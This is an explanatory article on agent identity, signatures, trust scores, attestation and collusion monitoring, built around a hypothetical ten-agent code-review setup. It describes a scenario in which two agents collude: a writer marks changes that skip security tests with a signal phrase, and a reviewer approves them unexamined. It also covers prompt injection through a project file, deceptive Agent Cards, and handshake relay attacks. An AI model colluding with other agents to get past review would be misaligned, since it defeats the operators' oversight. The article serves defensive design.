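# Identity, trust scores and collusion detection among cooperating AI agents

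## What identity, trust and collusion mean for AI agents

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that works toward a goal by calling tools (a search engine, a code editor, a payment service) and exchanging messages. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, where one agent divides a job among the others and collects the results. Some of the others belong to different companies, and some are copies of the first. An agent in such a group needs to know who sent a message and how far to trust the sender. The people who run the group also have to watch for agents that cooperate in ways nobody approved.

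Most of the available tools come from systems built for people and servers. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat an agent as a party with its own identity, 45.6% run agents on shared API keys (the secret strings that programs use to log in to a service), and the rest let agents borrow a human's credentials. If five agents log in with one key and one of them deletes a file, the service's log records the key but not which agent deleted the file.

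### Model, agent, instance and sponsor

A model is a very large set of numbers produced by training, called weights, together with the architecture that determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. An agent is a model plus a configuration, which consists of standing instructions (the system prompt), a set of tools and some credentials. An instance is one running copy. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a single agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once, and that two deployments of the same weights are the same model no matter how differently they behave.

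Confusing these levels leads to checks that verify the wrong thing. One common check computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and compares it with the model's published hash. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that all agents from one release share that hash, so it can identify an agent's release but not the individual agent.

All Boeing 747s have much in common, but each has its own tail number, which identifies its incident and maintenance records. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, use this comparison to argue that each instance of an AI system should have its own identifier. Two instances of one system can act differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one, or one malfunctioned. The paper defines an instance as a context window (the running text that a model works from) plus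 the user who started it, which is roughly one chat session. Oddly, this means that regenerating a response creates a new instance. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance more broadly, to include the software, the model, and that copy's state, memory and history. Under this definition, a copied agent becomes a new instance with its own identifier, and a sub-agent keeps a checkable link to the agent that created it.

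The link to the creator matters because counting instances does not settle how many agents there are. *How to Count AIs* (2026) opens with an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to tune a network, and asks whether that makes one agent or seventeen. It proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, so seventeen copies pursuing one plan might count as one agent. An investigator would want a separate log entry for each instance and a record of their common origin. That record matters in a case described in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), where an agent splits a harmful task among sub-agents. An identifier could tie the pieces back to the agent that handed them out.

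Every agent should also have a sponsor, the person or organisation answerable for it. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for the identity and trust component of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, requires each agent to carry the email address of an accountable human, because the agent itself cannot be held legally or organisationally accountable. A child agent inherits the sponsor of the agent that created it. Microsoft's documentation for Entra, its account management system, also allows the sponsor to be a group.

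### Ten agents that write and review code

Suppose a company uses ten agents to maintain its software. Six write code and four review it, and a change goes into the product as soon as one reviewer approves it. The company runs six of the ten agents itself, all on the same model. Two outside firms supply the other four.

| Agents | Job | Model | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1, W2, W3, W4 | write | Model A | the company |
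| R1, R2 | review | Model A | the company |
| W5, W6 | write | Model B | first outside firm |
| R3 | review | Model B | first outside firm |
| R4 | review | not disclosed | second outside firm |

Each agent normally runs as a single instance, though the company may start several copies of W1 on a busy day. Six writers and four reviewers make 24 possible pairings. In ten of them, the writer and reviewer run on the same model, with eight pairings on Model A and two on Model B. If R4's undisclosed model is also Model A, the number rises to fourteen. An ordinary purchasing decision can thus result in more than half the pairings sharing a model.

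### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The company can ask who any of these agents is, how reliable it has been, and whether it is secretly working with others. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the next.

Every change W5 submits carries a valid signature, and its sponsor is a real, reachable firm, so the company knows exactly which agent it is dealing with. W5 is still poor at its job. Of its last 50 changes, 15 broke a test. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, a comparison of how different protocols let agents trust each other, Hu and Rong (2025) write, "Verifiable identity is not the same as trustworthiness". They still count identity as a precondition, because without it nobody can trace a bad change to its source or build up a record for the agent that made it.

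A good record describes only how an agent behaved in the past. Suppose R4 has reviewed 1,000 changes and caught nearly every bug, but last night its supplier replaced the model behind it. R4's name, key and record are unchanged. Ramil and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this, in which someone registers a valid identifier, earns a high reputation and then swaps in a malicious model. Reliability also depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes reputation, an agent's public and checkable history, from trust, a private threshold that each delegator sets for the job at hand. The company might accept R3's record for page layouts but not for payment code. A trust score is a number computed from an agent's record and used to decide what the agent may do, so it has to serve as both reputation and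 trust.

Suppose W2 and R1 both have excellent records. W2 starts putting a certain harmless phrase in the comments of any change that skips a slow security test, and R1 approves changes that contain the phrase without examining them. This is collusion, which roughly means that agents coordinate, against the operator's intention, toward an outcome the operator did not approve. The identity check passes because each agent signs with its own key. Their trust scores may even go up, since W2's changes win approval and R1 finishes its reviews quickly. But R1 might also pass W2's bad code without any arrangement, because both run on Model A and overlook the same things, and the approval log would look much the same in either case.

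Microsoft's *Trust and Identity*, a tutorial for the Agent Governance Toolkit, names three critical questions: who the agent is, whether to trust it, and what it can do. These standard questions leave out collusion because each concerns one agent at a time. The company could answer all three correctly for both W2 and R1 and still learn nothing about the phrase in the comments.

### Key pairs and signatures

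An agent proves its identity to other agents with a key pair, two matched numbers (or sets of numbers) that software generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Under the US government's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (NIST, 2023), only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, and anyone can check it with the public key.

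A toy version of RSA, one of the approved methods, fits on a few lines. Let W1's public key be the pair 3233 and 17, and its private key 413. To sign a code change, W1's software first boils the change down to a short number, the digest. Say the digest is 2790. The software raises 2790 to the power 413, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder:

2790^413 mod 3233 = 65

The signature is 65. R1 receives the change and the signature, and undoes the operation with the public key:

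65^17 mod 3233 = 2790

R1's software also computes the digest of the change it received. If the result is 2790, the signature is good. If somebody altered a line on the way, the digest will be a different number, such as 2791, and the check fails. An attacker could break this toy key in seconds, because 3233 is 53 times 61 and the private key can be computed from those two factors. Real RSA keys are typically 2,048 to 4,096 bits long, and nobody has published a way to factor numbers that large. The AgentMesh draft prescribes Ed25519, which uses different mathematics but also has a secret key for signing and a public key for checking.

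A valid signature shows that someone with access to W1's private key signed exactly this text. A thief who copies the key can produce equally valid signatures, which is why NIST says the scheme's security depends on keeping private keys secret. The signature also doesn't show whether the code is good.

### False alarms, recall and AUROC

The company needs a monitor to detect the arrangement between W2 and R1, because no key or signature will reveal it. A monitor is a person, program or model that watches the agents and raises alarms. Three numbers describe how well a monitor performs.

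Suppose the agents complete 1,000 reviews in a month, 980 honest and 20 collusive. The monitor raises an alarm on 15 of the collusive reviews and 49 of the honest ones. Its recall, the share of collusive cases that raise an alarm, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of honest cases that raise one, is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Because honest reviews far outnumber collusive ones, 49 of the company's 64 alarms, about three in four, concern honest work.

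Most monitors give each case a suspicion score and let the operator choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the cases, regardless of that threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked collusive case scores higher than a randomly picked honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two collusive reviews score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one collusive and one honest review. The collusive review scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

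An operator cannot determine the false-alarm rate from that figure, because the rate depends on the alarm threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the same monitor flags one of two collusive reviews and no honest agents. At 0.35, it flags both reviews but also one of three honest agents.

### Six grounds for trusting another agent

Signatures and monitors are two of several ways to establish trust between agents. Hu and Rong divide the grounds for one agent to trust another into six types, and examine what each assumes and how an attacker would get around it. They draw on protocol documents and earlier research and take no measurements of their own, so their comparison is best read as a list of weak points.

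| Ground (Hu and Rong's term) | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed credential, usually from a third party (Brief) | that an issuer vouched for the agent's identity or for some property, such as a safety audit | whether the issuer was careful, or whether the agent still behaves that way |
| Self-description (Claim) | what the agent is supposed to do and how to reach it | whether any of that is true |
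| Cryptographic evidence (Proof) | that a stated action or computation took place, unaltered | whether the action was a good idea |
| Deposit at risk (Stake) | that somebody loses money if misconduct comes to light | misconduct that nobody detects, or a party willing to forfeit the deposit |
| Ratings and history (Reputation) | how earlier dealings went, according to those who rated them | whether the raters were honest, or how the agent will act when more is at stake |
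| Technical limits (Constraint) | which actions are out of the agent's reach | whether the agent deserves trust in what remains within reach |

Proof is the strongest of the six for what it covers, but Hu and Rong note that proofs "guarantee integrity, not alignment", so an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy. Proof also takes a lot of resources and works only for tasks specified precisely enough to check. Reputation can cover fuzzy qualities, such as whether a review was thoughtful, but it builds up slowly, puts newcomers at a disadvantage and gives owners reason to behave well only until a large betrayal would gain them more than good behavior.

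They conclude that no single basis for trust is enough and that the mix should depend on the possible harm. Self-descriptions and credentials are enough for reading public documents. For an action with serious consequences, they want proofs or independent validation, a substantial deposit and tight limits on access. Reputation can help rank candidates for such an action, but in their view it should never replace a check. In the code-review example, the company could let R4 comment on drafts based on its supplier's description, but require much more before R4's approval alone can change the payment system.

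Their account treats collusion mainly as a way to defeat the other mechanisms. Raters can collude to inflate a score, or the parties who judge misconduct can collude to prevent a deposit from being forfeited. The company could not detect that W2 and R1 are colluding by using any one of the six mechanisms alone, but constraint would limit the damage the pair can do even if nobody notices.

Existing protocols each use a few of the six. Google's A2A, a standard for messages between agents, relies on agents' descriptions of themselves and on limits set by the operator. This works inside a company that already knows its participants, but less well among strangers. AP2, a payment protocol from Google, PayPal and others, adds signed mandates that record what a user authorised. ERC-8004, a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, sets up public registries for identity, reputation and validation. Its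 design covers the most of the six, but its use has lagged behind. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports a finding by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that early adoption of ERC-8004 consists largely of registrations, and that only a small subset has richer evidence about what the agents have done.

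## How one agent proves its identity to another

In October 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI shopping agent, from buying on its site. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, Amazon complains that Meta never requested access, that Muse browses without identifying itself as an agent, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage that the model never reads. Amazon's terms now require an agent to identify itself with a short piece of text in its web requests, and Muse does not send it.

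The text would be weak evidence even if Muse sent it, because any program, including a fraudster's bot, could send the same text. For now Amazon recognises Muse by its traffic patterns, a method the article calls expensive and brittle. The author grants that a platform may set its own rules, but if every platform does so, every developer has to build a separate handshake for each one. Better evidence would be something only the real Muse could produce, such as a signature over a number Amazon has just made up.

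### The AgentMesh drafts

AgentMesh specifies such a procedure, from the first key to the final revocation. Microsoft (2026) released it as open-source software in April 2026 as part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, which has seven packages that a company can install separately. The identity specification is a draft dated 17 May 2026, and there seems to be no later version. In June, the menu on Microsoft's documentation site listed only one identity and trust specification, and the changelog page was empty.

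The code has been updated faster than the text. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, covers the code up to version 4.1.0 but still classes it as a public preview. Rubinlake found no production deployments to cite and notes that independent testers have published 15 ways to bypass the toolkit's controls.

A companion draft, Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), describes the same handshake with stricter rules. The two texts conflict on several points that determine whether an impostor gets in. The companion draft is dated July 2025, about seven months before the creation date that Rubinlake gives for the public repository, so the dates don't settle which text prevails.

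### Keys, identifiers and the registry

Suppose W5, the writing agent from the first outside firm, is about to join the company's group. Its software generates an Ed25519 key pair and an identifier made up of the prefix "did:mesh:" and 32 random hexadecimal characters (128 bits). Microsoft's *ADR 0001* (2026), a record of the design decision, gives size and speed as the reasons for choosing Ed25519, since agents sign and verify constantly. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, while a signature made with a 2,048-bit RSA key takes 256. However, a company whose systems handle only RSA needs an adapter.

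A random identifier has no mathematical link to the key, so somebody must maintain a reliable record of which key goes with which identifier. With that record, W5 can change its key and keep its identifier. The companion draft instead describes the identifier as derived from the public key. Anyone could then confirm the match by recomputing the identifier, but W5 would need a new one whenever it changed its key.

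That record is the registry, to which W5's firm submits the identifier, the public key, a readable name and the sponsor's email address. The registry rejects any identifier that another agent already holds. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, explains why agents need something like it. When an agent signs with a key it generated itself, the other party has no basis for accepting the claim, so an authority that both sides recognise has to vouch for the key. AgentMesh's registry may require supporting evidence before it admits an agent, but the draft makes this optional. If the registry requires none, an impostor could register an agent called "W5" before the real firm does, and every later check would confirm the impostor's key.

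W5 then publishes a card that describes what it can do. W5's signature covers the name, description, capabilities, trust score, identifier and public key on the card. It doesn't cover the free-form metadata or the time of signing, so somebody could change either without invalidating the signature. Anyone reading the card should check the signature against the key in the registry. The companion draft also permits a check against the key printed on the card, but warns that an attacker can make a card with their own key and a matching signature.

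### The handshake and its ten checks

R1, one of the company's reviewers, must now confirm that it is talking to W5. R1 sends a challenge that contains an ID, the current time and a nonce, which is a random number meant to be used only once. The nonce is 256 bits long. If R1 sent a million challenges every second for a century, the chance of any two nonces matching would be about 4 in 10^47.

W5 has 30 seconds to answer. It picks a nonce, then joins the challenge ID, R1's nonce, its own nonce and its identifier into one string. It signs the string and returns the signature with its public key, a list of its capabilities and its trust score. R1 then makes the ten checks set out in Microsoft's May draft.

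| | R1 checks that | What the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the challenge ID belongs to a challenge still awaiting an answer | a second use of an answer that R1 has already processed |
| 2 | the 30 seconds have not run out | a stale answer |
| 3 | the response nonce equals the nonce in the challenge | replay of an answer recorded in an earlier handshake (as intended) |
| 4 | the identifier is the one R1 expected | another agent answering in W5's place under its own name |
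| 5 | the signature fits the signed string | a forger without the private key, or a change to the string in transit |
| 6 | the registry lists the agent as active | an unknown, suspended or revoked agent |
| 7 | the public key matches the one in the registry | a substituted key |
| 8 | the extra freshness nonce came back, if R1 asked for one | old evidence presented as new |
| 9 | the trust score reaches the required level | a correctly identified agent with a poor record |
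| 10 | the agent has the required capabilities | an agent outside its permitted job |

Check 3 can't work as written. The draft defines the response nonce as W5's own random number, which will practically never equal R1's, so code that followed the text would reject every honest agent. The companion draft has only eight checks and omits this one. The omission doesn't weaken security, because W5 signs a string that includes R1's nonce. If an attacker replays yesterday's answer, the signature covers yesterday's nonce and check 5 fails.

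Checks 5 and 7 depend on each other. An attacker who knows W5's identifier can generate a new key pair, sign a fresh challenge with it and send the new public key along with the answer. The signature is valid for that key, so only the comparison with the registry exposes the switch. But the May draft calls for checks 6 and 7 only "if a registry is available". Without one, the attacker passes as W5. Under the companion draft, R1 refuses the handshake when it has no registry.

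Neither list of checks stops a relay, because the signed string identifies W5 but not the agent that sent the challenge. An attacker can pose as W5 to R1 and receive R1's challenge. The attacker then opens a handshake with the real W5, passes on the same ID and nonce, and returns W5's signed answer to R1 within the 30 seconds. Every check succeeds, and R1 believes the attacker is W5. R1 could prevent this by also requiring mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends present certificates, with W5's identifier in the other end's certificate. The companion draft recommends using the two together but doesn't require it.

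A single exchange proves only W5's identity to R1. To verify R1's identity, W5 has to send its own challenge.

R1 may store and reuse a successful handshake result for 15 minutes. In the companion draft's sequence, R1 checks for this stored result before it contacts the registry. If R1 verifies W5 at 10:00 and the company revokes W5 at 10:01, R1 can keep accepting W5 until 10:15. R1 can avoid this delay by requiring a new handshake every time, which should take under 200 milliseconds.

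### Credentials, key rotation and revocation

For everyday calls, W5 carries a credential, a random 256-bit string tied to a list of capabilities and resources. A service accepts the credential from whoever presents it. The issuer keeps only a hash of the string, so a thief who copies the issuer's database gets nothing usable. By default a credential lasts 15 minutes, so W5 uses at least 96 a day. A credential stolen at a random moment will work for another seven and a half minutes on average.

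Under the draft, W5 obtains a replacement shortly before its old credential expires, and the two overlap so that no call fails during the change. But the draft also defines a credential as valid only while its status is "active", and replacing a credential changes its status to "rotated". A service that applies this definition strictly will therefore reject the old credential as soon as it is replaced.

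The private key behind W5's signatures lasts longer, 24 hours by default. To replace it, W5 generates a new pair and uses the old private key to sign a message that contains both public keys. Anyone who knew the old public key can check the message and accept the new one. But a thief with a copy of the old private key can sign such a message too, and move W5's name to a key that the real W5 doesn't have. Daily rotation helps only if the key changes before the thief uses it. Otherwise the company needs a way to restore W5's key that doesn't depend on the stolen one, such as a telephone call to the sponsor.

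Rotation also makes old signatures harder to audit. AgentMesh keeps the last five keys by default, which cover less than a week when the key changes daily. An auditor who wants to verify a change that W5 signed last month will need a separate archive of W5's public keys.

An operator can suspend W5's identity, which is reversible, or revoke it, which the draft calls final. Reactivating a suspended agent takes an explicit override only if the recorded reason contains the word "security", so an agent suspended for a "stolen key" could be reactivated without one. The draft also provides for a separate revocation list, whose entries can expire on a set date or be removed by an operator. An agent could therefore disappear from the list while its status still reads "revoked", so a company that uses both needs to decide whether the list or the status takes precedence.

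### Where the draft fails open

A system fails closed if it denies access whenever something goes wrong. The May draft makes this a general rule, under which any failure to verify identity or trust must lead to denial and never to "a permissive default". Its table of failures contradicts the rule in two places.

When a trust score lookup fails, the software returns 500 out of 1,000, which is also the draft's suggested threshold for allowing an action. Suppose R4's score has dropped to 250, low enough for AgentMesh to withdraw its credentials automatically. If the score database then goes down, the lookup returns 500 for R4, and it may act again. R4 would still be blocked at 700, the companion draft's default threshold for trusting another agent. New agents also start at 500, which causes a separate problem.

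When an agent is not on the revocation list, the software returns "not revoked". This is correct in normal operation, but the draft allows the list to be kept in a program's memory, where a restart erases it. The software then returns "not revoked" for every agent that was on the list. Check 6 will still catch an agent whose registry status is "revoked", if there is a registry. A safer design would date and sign the list and refuse all agents when the latest copy is missing or too old.

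The self-reported trust score opens another gap. Check 9 compares "the peer's trust score" with the required level, but the May draft doesn't specify whether that means the score in the registry or the one W5 put in its answer. If a programmer uses the reported score, an agent with a score of 250 can report 950. The reported score also isn't part of the signed string, so a third party could change it in transit. Microsoft's companion draft closes the gap by requiring the registry's score and forbidding access decisions based on the reported one.

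Credentials have a similar weakness. A credential with an empty resource list grants access to every resource, so a bug that loses the list gives W5 access to all resources when it should have none.

All four problems have simple fixes: treating a failed lookup as a refusal, requiring a current revocation list, taking scores only from the registry, and reading an empty list as no access. Anyone who installs AgentMesh should test for each fix, because the phrase "fail closed" in the specification doesn't guarantee any of them.

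### SPIFFE certificates

AgentMesh can work alongside other identity schemes, such as SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for identifying programs inside a company's own infrastructure. The platform that starts a program checks what the program is and where it runs, then gives it a short-lived certificate. In AgentMesh's version, the certificate lasts an hour, and the software renews it when less than ten minutes remain.

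With SPIFFE, the company doesn't have to store a password or long-lived key in W1's configuration, where it could leak. Two programs can also use their certificates to set up mutual TLS directly. SPIFFE works best where one organisation controls the machines. An outside firm has its own "trust domain", the area within which a given authority's certificates are accepted, so the two organisations must first agree to accept each other's certificates. Sharif objects more generally that TLS certificates identify the machine and common login standards identify the client application, but neither identifies the agent that runs inside and decides what to do. If the company runs four writing agents in one process, they could all share one certificate.

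### Signed Agent Cards in A2A

A2A, which Google started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is the most prominent option between organisations. Each A2A agent publishes an Agent Card at a fixed address on its web domain. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include a name, a description, a version, the agent's skills and the addresses where it takes requests. Signatures are optional.

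Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol defines how to sign a card. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that looks after A2A, the signer first puts the card into canonical form, with its fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces. Otherwise, two cards with the same content in a different order would produce different hashes. The signer then signs the canonical card. The signature identifies the key and can include a web address for fetching it.

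Signing is still voluntary. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of legal infrastructure for agents, finds that the specification as it stood on 2 November 2026 permits signatures and advises clients to verify them when present. An attacker who has altered a card can therefore delete the signature, and a client will accept the card like any other unsigned one unless the client's owner has decided to require signatures. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, also leaves each operator to choose which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a signer withdraws one. A client that fetches the key from whatever address the card supplies would accept a forged card signed with the forger's own key.

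Few agents publish a card at all. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 public Agent Cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The count excludes agents inside company networks. A reliable figure for the share of cards that are signed is hard to find. The nearest comparison is Sharif's own survey of more than 1,900 servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to reach their tools. He found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or replay protection. The survey covered tool servers, not agents, and Sharif is arguing for a standard to fix the problem, but his figure gives little reason to expect that agents sign their cards when signing is optional.

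A signature also can't stop an agent from lying about itself in its card. *We Have All the Cards* describes ten kinds of manipulation, including false capabilities and text designed to make other agents choose the card's owner. The paper introduces a checker that uses a language model to read the card before anyone calls the agent. The best model caught 97.0% of the test attacks planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean cards. Real attackers can adjust their wording until it passes the checker, so the checker would probably catch a smaller share of their attacks.

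A2A relies on existing identity systems to secure the connection. According to *The Identity Mesh*, each agent's card states which method the agent accepts, such as OAuth (the standard behind many "log in with" buttons) or mutual TLS. In *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, Trent (2026) points out that identity information can be lost at the next step. If R1 asks W5 for help over A2A and W5 then calls a database, the request may identify only a general service account, with no record of R1 or the person R1 works for. A delegation chain is used to pass that information along.

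### Decentralised identifiers and on-chain registries

A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name in a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium. Looking it up yields a small document that lists the owner's public keys. The main benefit is that an agent can keep its name when it changes keys or moves to another host. DIDs also don't require a single company to issue all the names. AgentMesh's identifiers follow the format, and its software can export the matching document. But looking up a "did:mesh" name requires AgentMesh's registry, which the draft describes as centralised, so W5's identifier still depends on whoever runs that registry.

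An on-chain registry such as ERC-8004's keeps the record on a public blockchain, where anyone can read which key belongs to an agent and no single operator can quietly rewrite the entry or take it offline. This suits agents whose owners have never met and share no common authority. However, updates take time and usually cost a fee, and the blockchain cannot verify whether the person who registers "W5" is connected to the firm. Slow updates also make it harder to provide the short credential lifetimes and dependable revocation that Hu and Rong recommend.

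The company in the example would gain little from a blockchain. It can give its own six agents SPIFFE certificates, and ask the two outside firms for signed cards and a handshake, checked against keys it has confirmed with each firm directly. Amazon and Meta share no registry, but they could do without one. If Meta published a public key on its domain and Muse signed its requests with the matching private key, Amazon could verify that they came from Meta's agent. Amazon could not force Muse to sign, and it would still have to rely on behaviour to detect an agent that browses exactly like a person.

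## Attesting the software, the model and the sponsor behind an agent

When W5 passes the handshake, R1 learns that the other end holds W5's private key. The first outside firm could since have rewritten W5's program or switched it from Model B to a cheaper one, and the signatures would look the same. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group, calls one version of this problem "identity drift". Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* explains that an agent's capabilities change while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same.

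To detect such changes, the company needs attestation, which is signed evidence about an agent that another party can check. Hardware can supply good evidence about the code. Evidence about the model is harder to get, and evidence about the sponsor depends on records that people keep.

### Remote attestation

The standard vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, an architecture for remote attestation that Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2023. It defines three main roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to allow. In the code-review example, the attester is the machine that runs W5, the verifier is a checking service run by the company, and the relying party is the company's code repository.

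If W5's own software wrote the evidence, a tampered version could report the hash of the original. A trusted execution environment solves this because the processor produces the evidence. The environment is an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the administrator. Intel and AMD build this feature into server processors, and Nvidia offers a version for its data-centre chips. A typical check has five steps.

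1. The firm starts W5, and the processor hashes the software as it loads. The resulting hash is called the measurement. W5 then generates its key pair inside the protected memory.
2. The verifier sends a fresh nonce.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of W5's public key. The signing key belongs to the hardware, and the manufacturer certifies it.
4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It then compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash that the approved version of W5 should produce.
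5. The verifier sends its result to the repository, which decides what W5 may do.

The public key in step 3 ties the report to the handshake. Without it, the firm could run the approved program on one machine to produce the report and do the real work on another. Because W5's key changes daily, the firm would need a new report every day.

The nonce lets the verifier tell that the evidence is recent, a property called freshness. RFC 9334 also allows timestamps, which need synchronized clocks, and epoch identifiers, which are values sent to everyone at intervals. All three methods show when the report was made, but the measurement in it was taken when the software loaded. If W5 has been running for three weeks, a report signed a second ago still describes what the processor loaded three weeks ago.

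W5 can also collect a result from the verifier and show it to several services, which RFC 9334 calls the passport model. This saves work, but a service may rely on a result that is hours old. In the background-check model, each service forwards W5's evidence to the verifier.

Microsoft's AgentMesh draft cites RFC 9334 only for the freshness nonce. An agent includes this nonce in its signed answer, but the answer has no field for a measurement of the agent's software. R1 can therefore tell that the signature is recent, but not what software the agent is running.

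### What a measurement leaves open

A successful check shows that a genuine processor loaded particular code. Somebody still has to read that code and decide whether to approve it. If W5 fetches its system prompt or tool list after starting, the measurement doesn't cover them.

The report probably doesn't cover the model either. If W5 sends its requests to Model B over the internet, the report describes W5's program but not the model that makes the decisions. To close this gap, the provider of Model B would have to run the model in protected hardware, hash the weights as they load and include that hash in its own evidence. Agents on personal computers are even harder to attest. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, notes that many people expect cloud deployments to make better use of security built into hardware, but that local deployments will persist.

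Attestation also can't show whether injected text is steering the agent. Suppose W5 opens a project's instruction file where an attacker has hidden a request to add a new administrator. The text enters the protected memory as ordinary input. If the model obeys, the approved program is still running unchanged, so the reports from before and after the attack show the same measurement. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy that hides them will stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has.

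The hardware can be compromised too. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used a cheap device placed between a server's processor and its memory to extract the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can forge a report for software that never ran. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the outside firm has, so the company should prefer evidence from a data centre that the firm doesn't control.

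### Testing from outside which model answers

When a provider offers no attestation, the company can send the model questions and study the answers. Some tests pick the most likely model from a list, and others check whether an endpoint (the address where a model takes requests) serves a given model unaltered.

LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese introduced in 2024, is of the first kind. It sends a model a few questions chosen because different models answer them differently, then passes the answers to a classifier. With eight questions, it identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. The company could use a test like this on R4, whose supplier hasn't disclosed its model. But the published accuracy applies to models the classifier was trained to recognize, and R4's answers pass through the supplier's software, which may filter or rewrite them.

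Gao, Liang and Guestrin took the second approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They collected answers to the same prompts from an endpoint and from a reference copy of the model, and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations they tried. Of the 31 commercial Llama endpoints they tested, 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because the provider may have compressed the model to save money or changed some other setting.

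At its usual setting, such a test wrongly flags 5% of unaltered endpoints. If a company tests 100 endpoints, of which 10 are altered, it can expect to catch about eight of those and wrongly flag four or five unaltered ones, so more than a third of its alarms would be false.

A dishonest supplier can improve its odds of escaping detection by substituting another model for only some requests. If R4's supplier sends a random tenth of requests to a cheaper model, the probability that eight test questions all reach the advertised model is 0.9^8, or about 43%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examined this kind of substitution and found that tests based on text alone have trouble detecting subtle or adaptive changes. Log-probabilities, which show how likely each word was according to the model, give stronger evidence, but many providers don't release them. All these results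 come from 2024 and 2025, so a company should measure the error rates again on the models it uses.

### How firmly a sponsor is bound to an agent

AgentMesh requires every agent to have a human sponsor, but the software checks only that the sponsor's email address contains an "@". A separate field records whether anyone has verified the sponsor, and it defaults to "false". Microsoft recommends verification before an agent's score rises above the "standard" tier, which runs from 500 to 699. Agents start at 500, which already permits most actions, so an agent could begin work with a made-up sponsor address such as "nobody@nowhere".

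A confirmation email would show that someone reads the mailbox, but not that this person is authorized to answer for the outside firm. Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, assessed this problem for government services in November 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, she rated existing systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. Ways to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority were still "to be built".

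Some countries have parts of a solution, such as Finland's Suomi.fi service, which lets an online service check in real time whether someone may act for another person or an organisation. Without such a service, the company could look up the outside firm in a business register, call the number listed there and ask who is responsible for W5.

### Delegation chains

Agents often pass part of a job to other agents, which then need the authority to do it. People delegate authority unsafely when a system makes it hard to do properly. The Decentralized Identity Foundation gives the example of Bob, who has access to a file that belongs to Alice and wants to share it with Carol. If he needs Alice's help to share it and she is away, he will probably give Carol his password.

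A delegation chain is a signed record of who passed which permissions to whom. Under the AgentMesh rules, each link names a parent agent and a child agent, lists the parent's permissions and those it passes on, and includes the parent's signature. Each link also contains its own hash and the hash of the link before it, so changing a link breaks its connection to the next. An agent may pass on only permissions it has, and never the wildcard "*", which stands for every permission.

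Suppose Lena, the company's head of engineering, sponsors W1 and allows it to read all code, change the payment code and run tests. W1 starts a helper, T1, to look for a bug in the payment code. T1 starts a second helper, T2, to read the files. An attacker who controls an agent called E gets a copy of the first link from a log and adds a false second link. The hash in the table is made up and shortened.

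| | First link | Genuine second link | Forged second link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | W1 to T1 | T1 to T2 | T1 to E |
| Parent's stated permissions | read:*, write:payments, run:tests | read:payments, run:tests | write:payments |
| Permissions passed on | read:payments, run:tests | read:payments | write:payments |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Previous hash | none | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Signature | W1's | T1's | random characters |

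In the genuine chain, permissions shrink at each step. T2 can read the payment code but can't change it or run tests, and it can't give another agent permission to do either.

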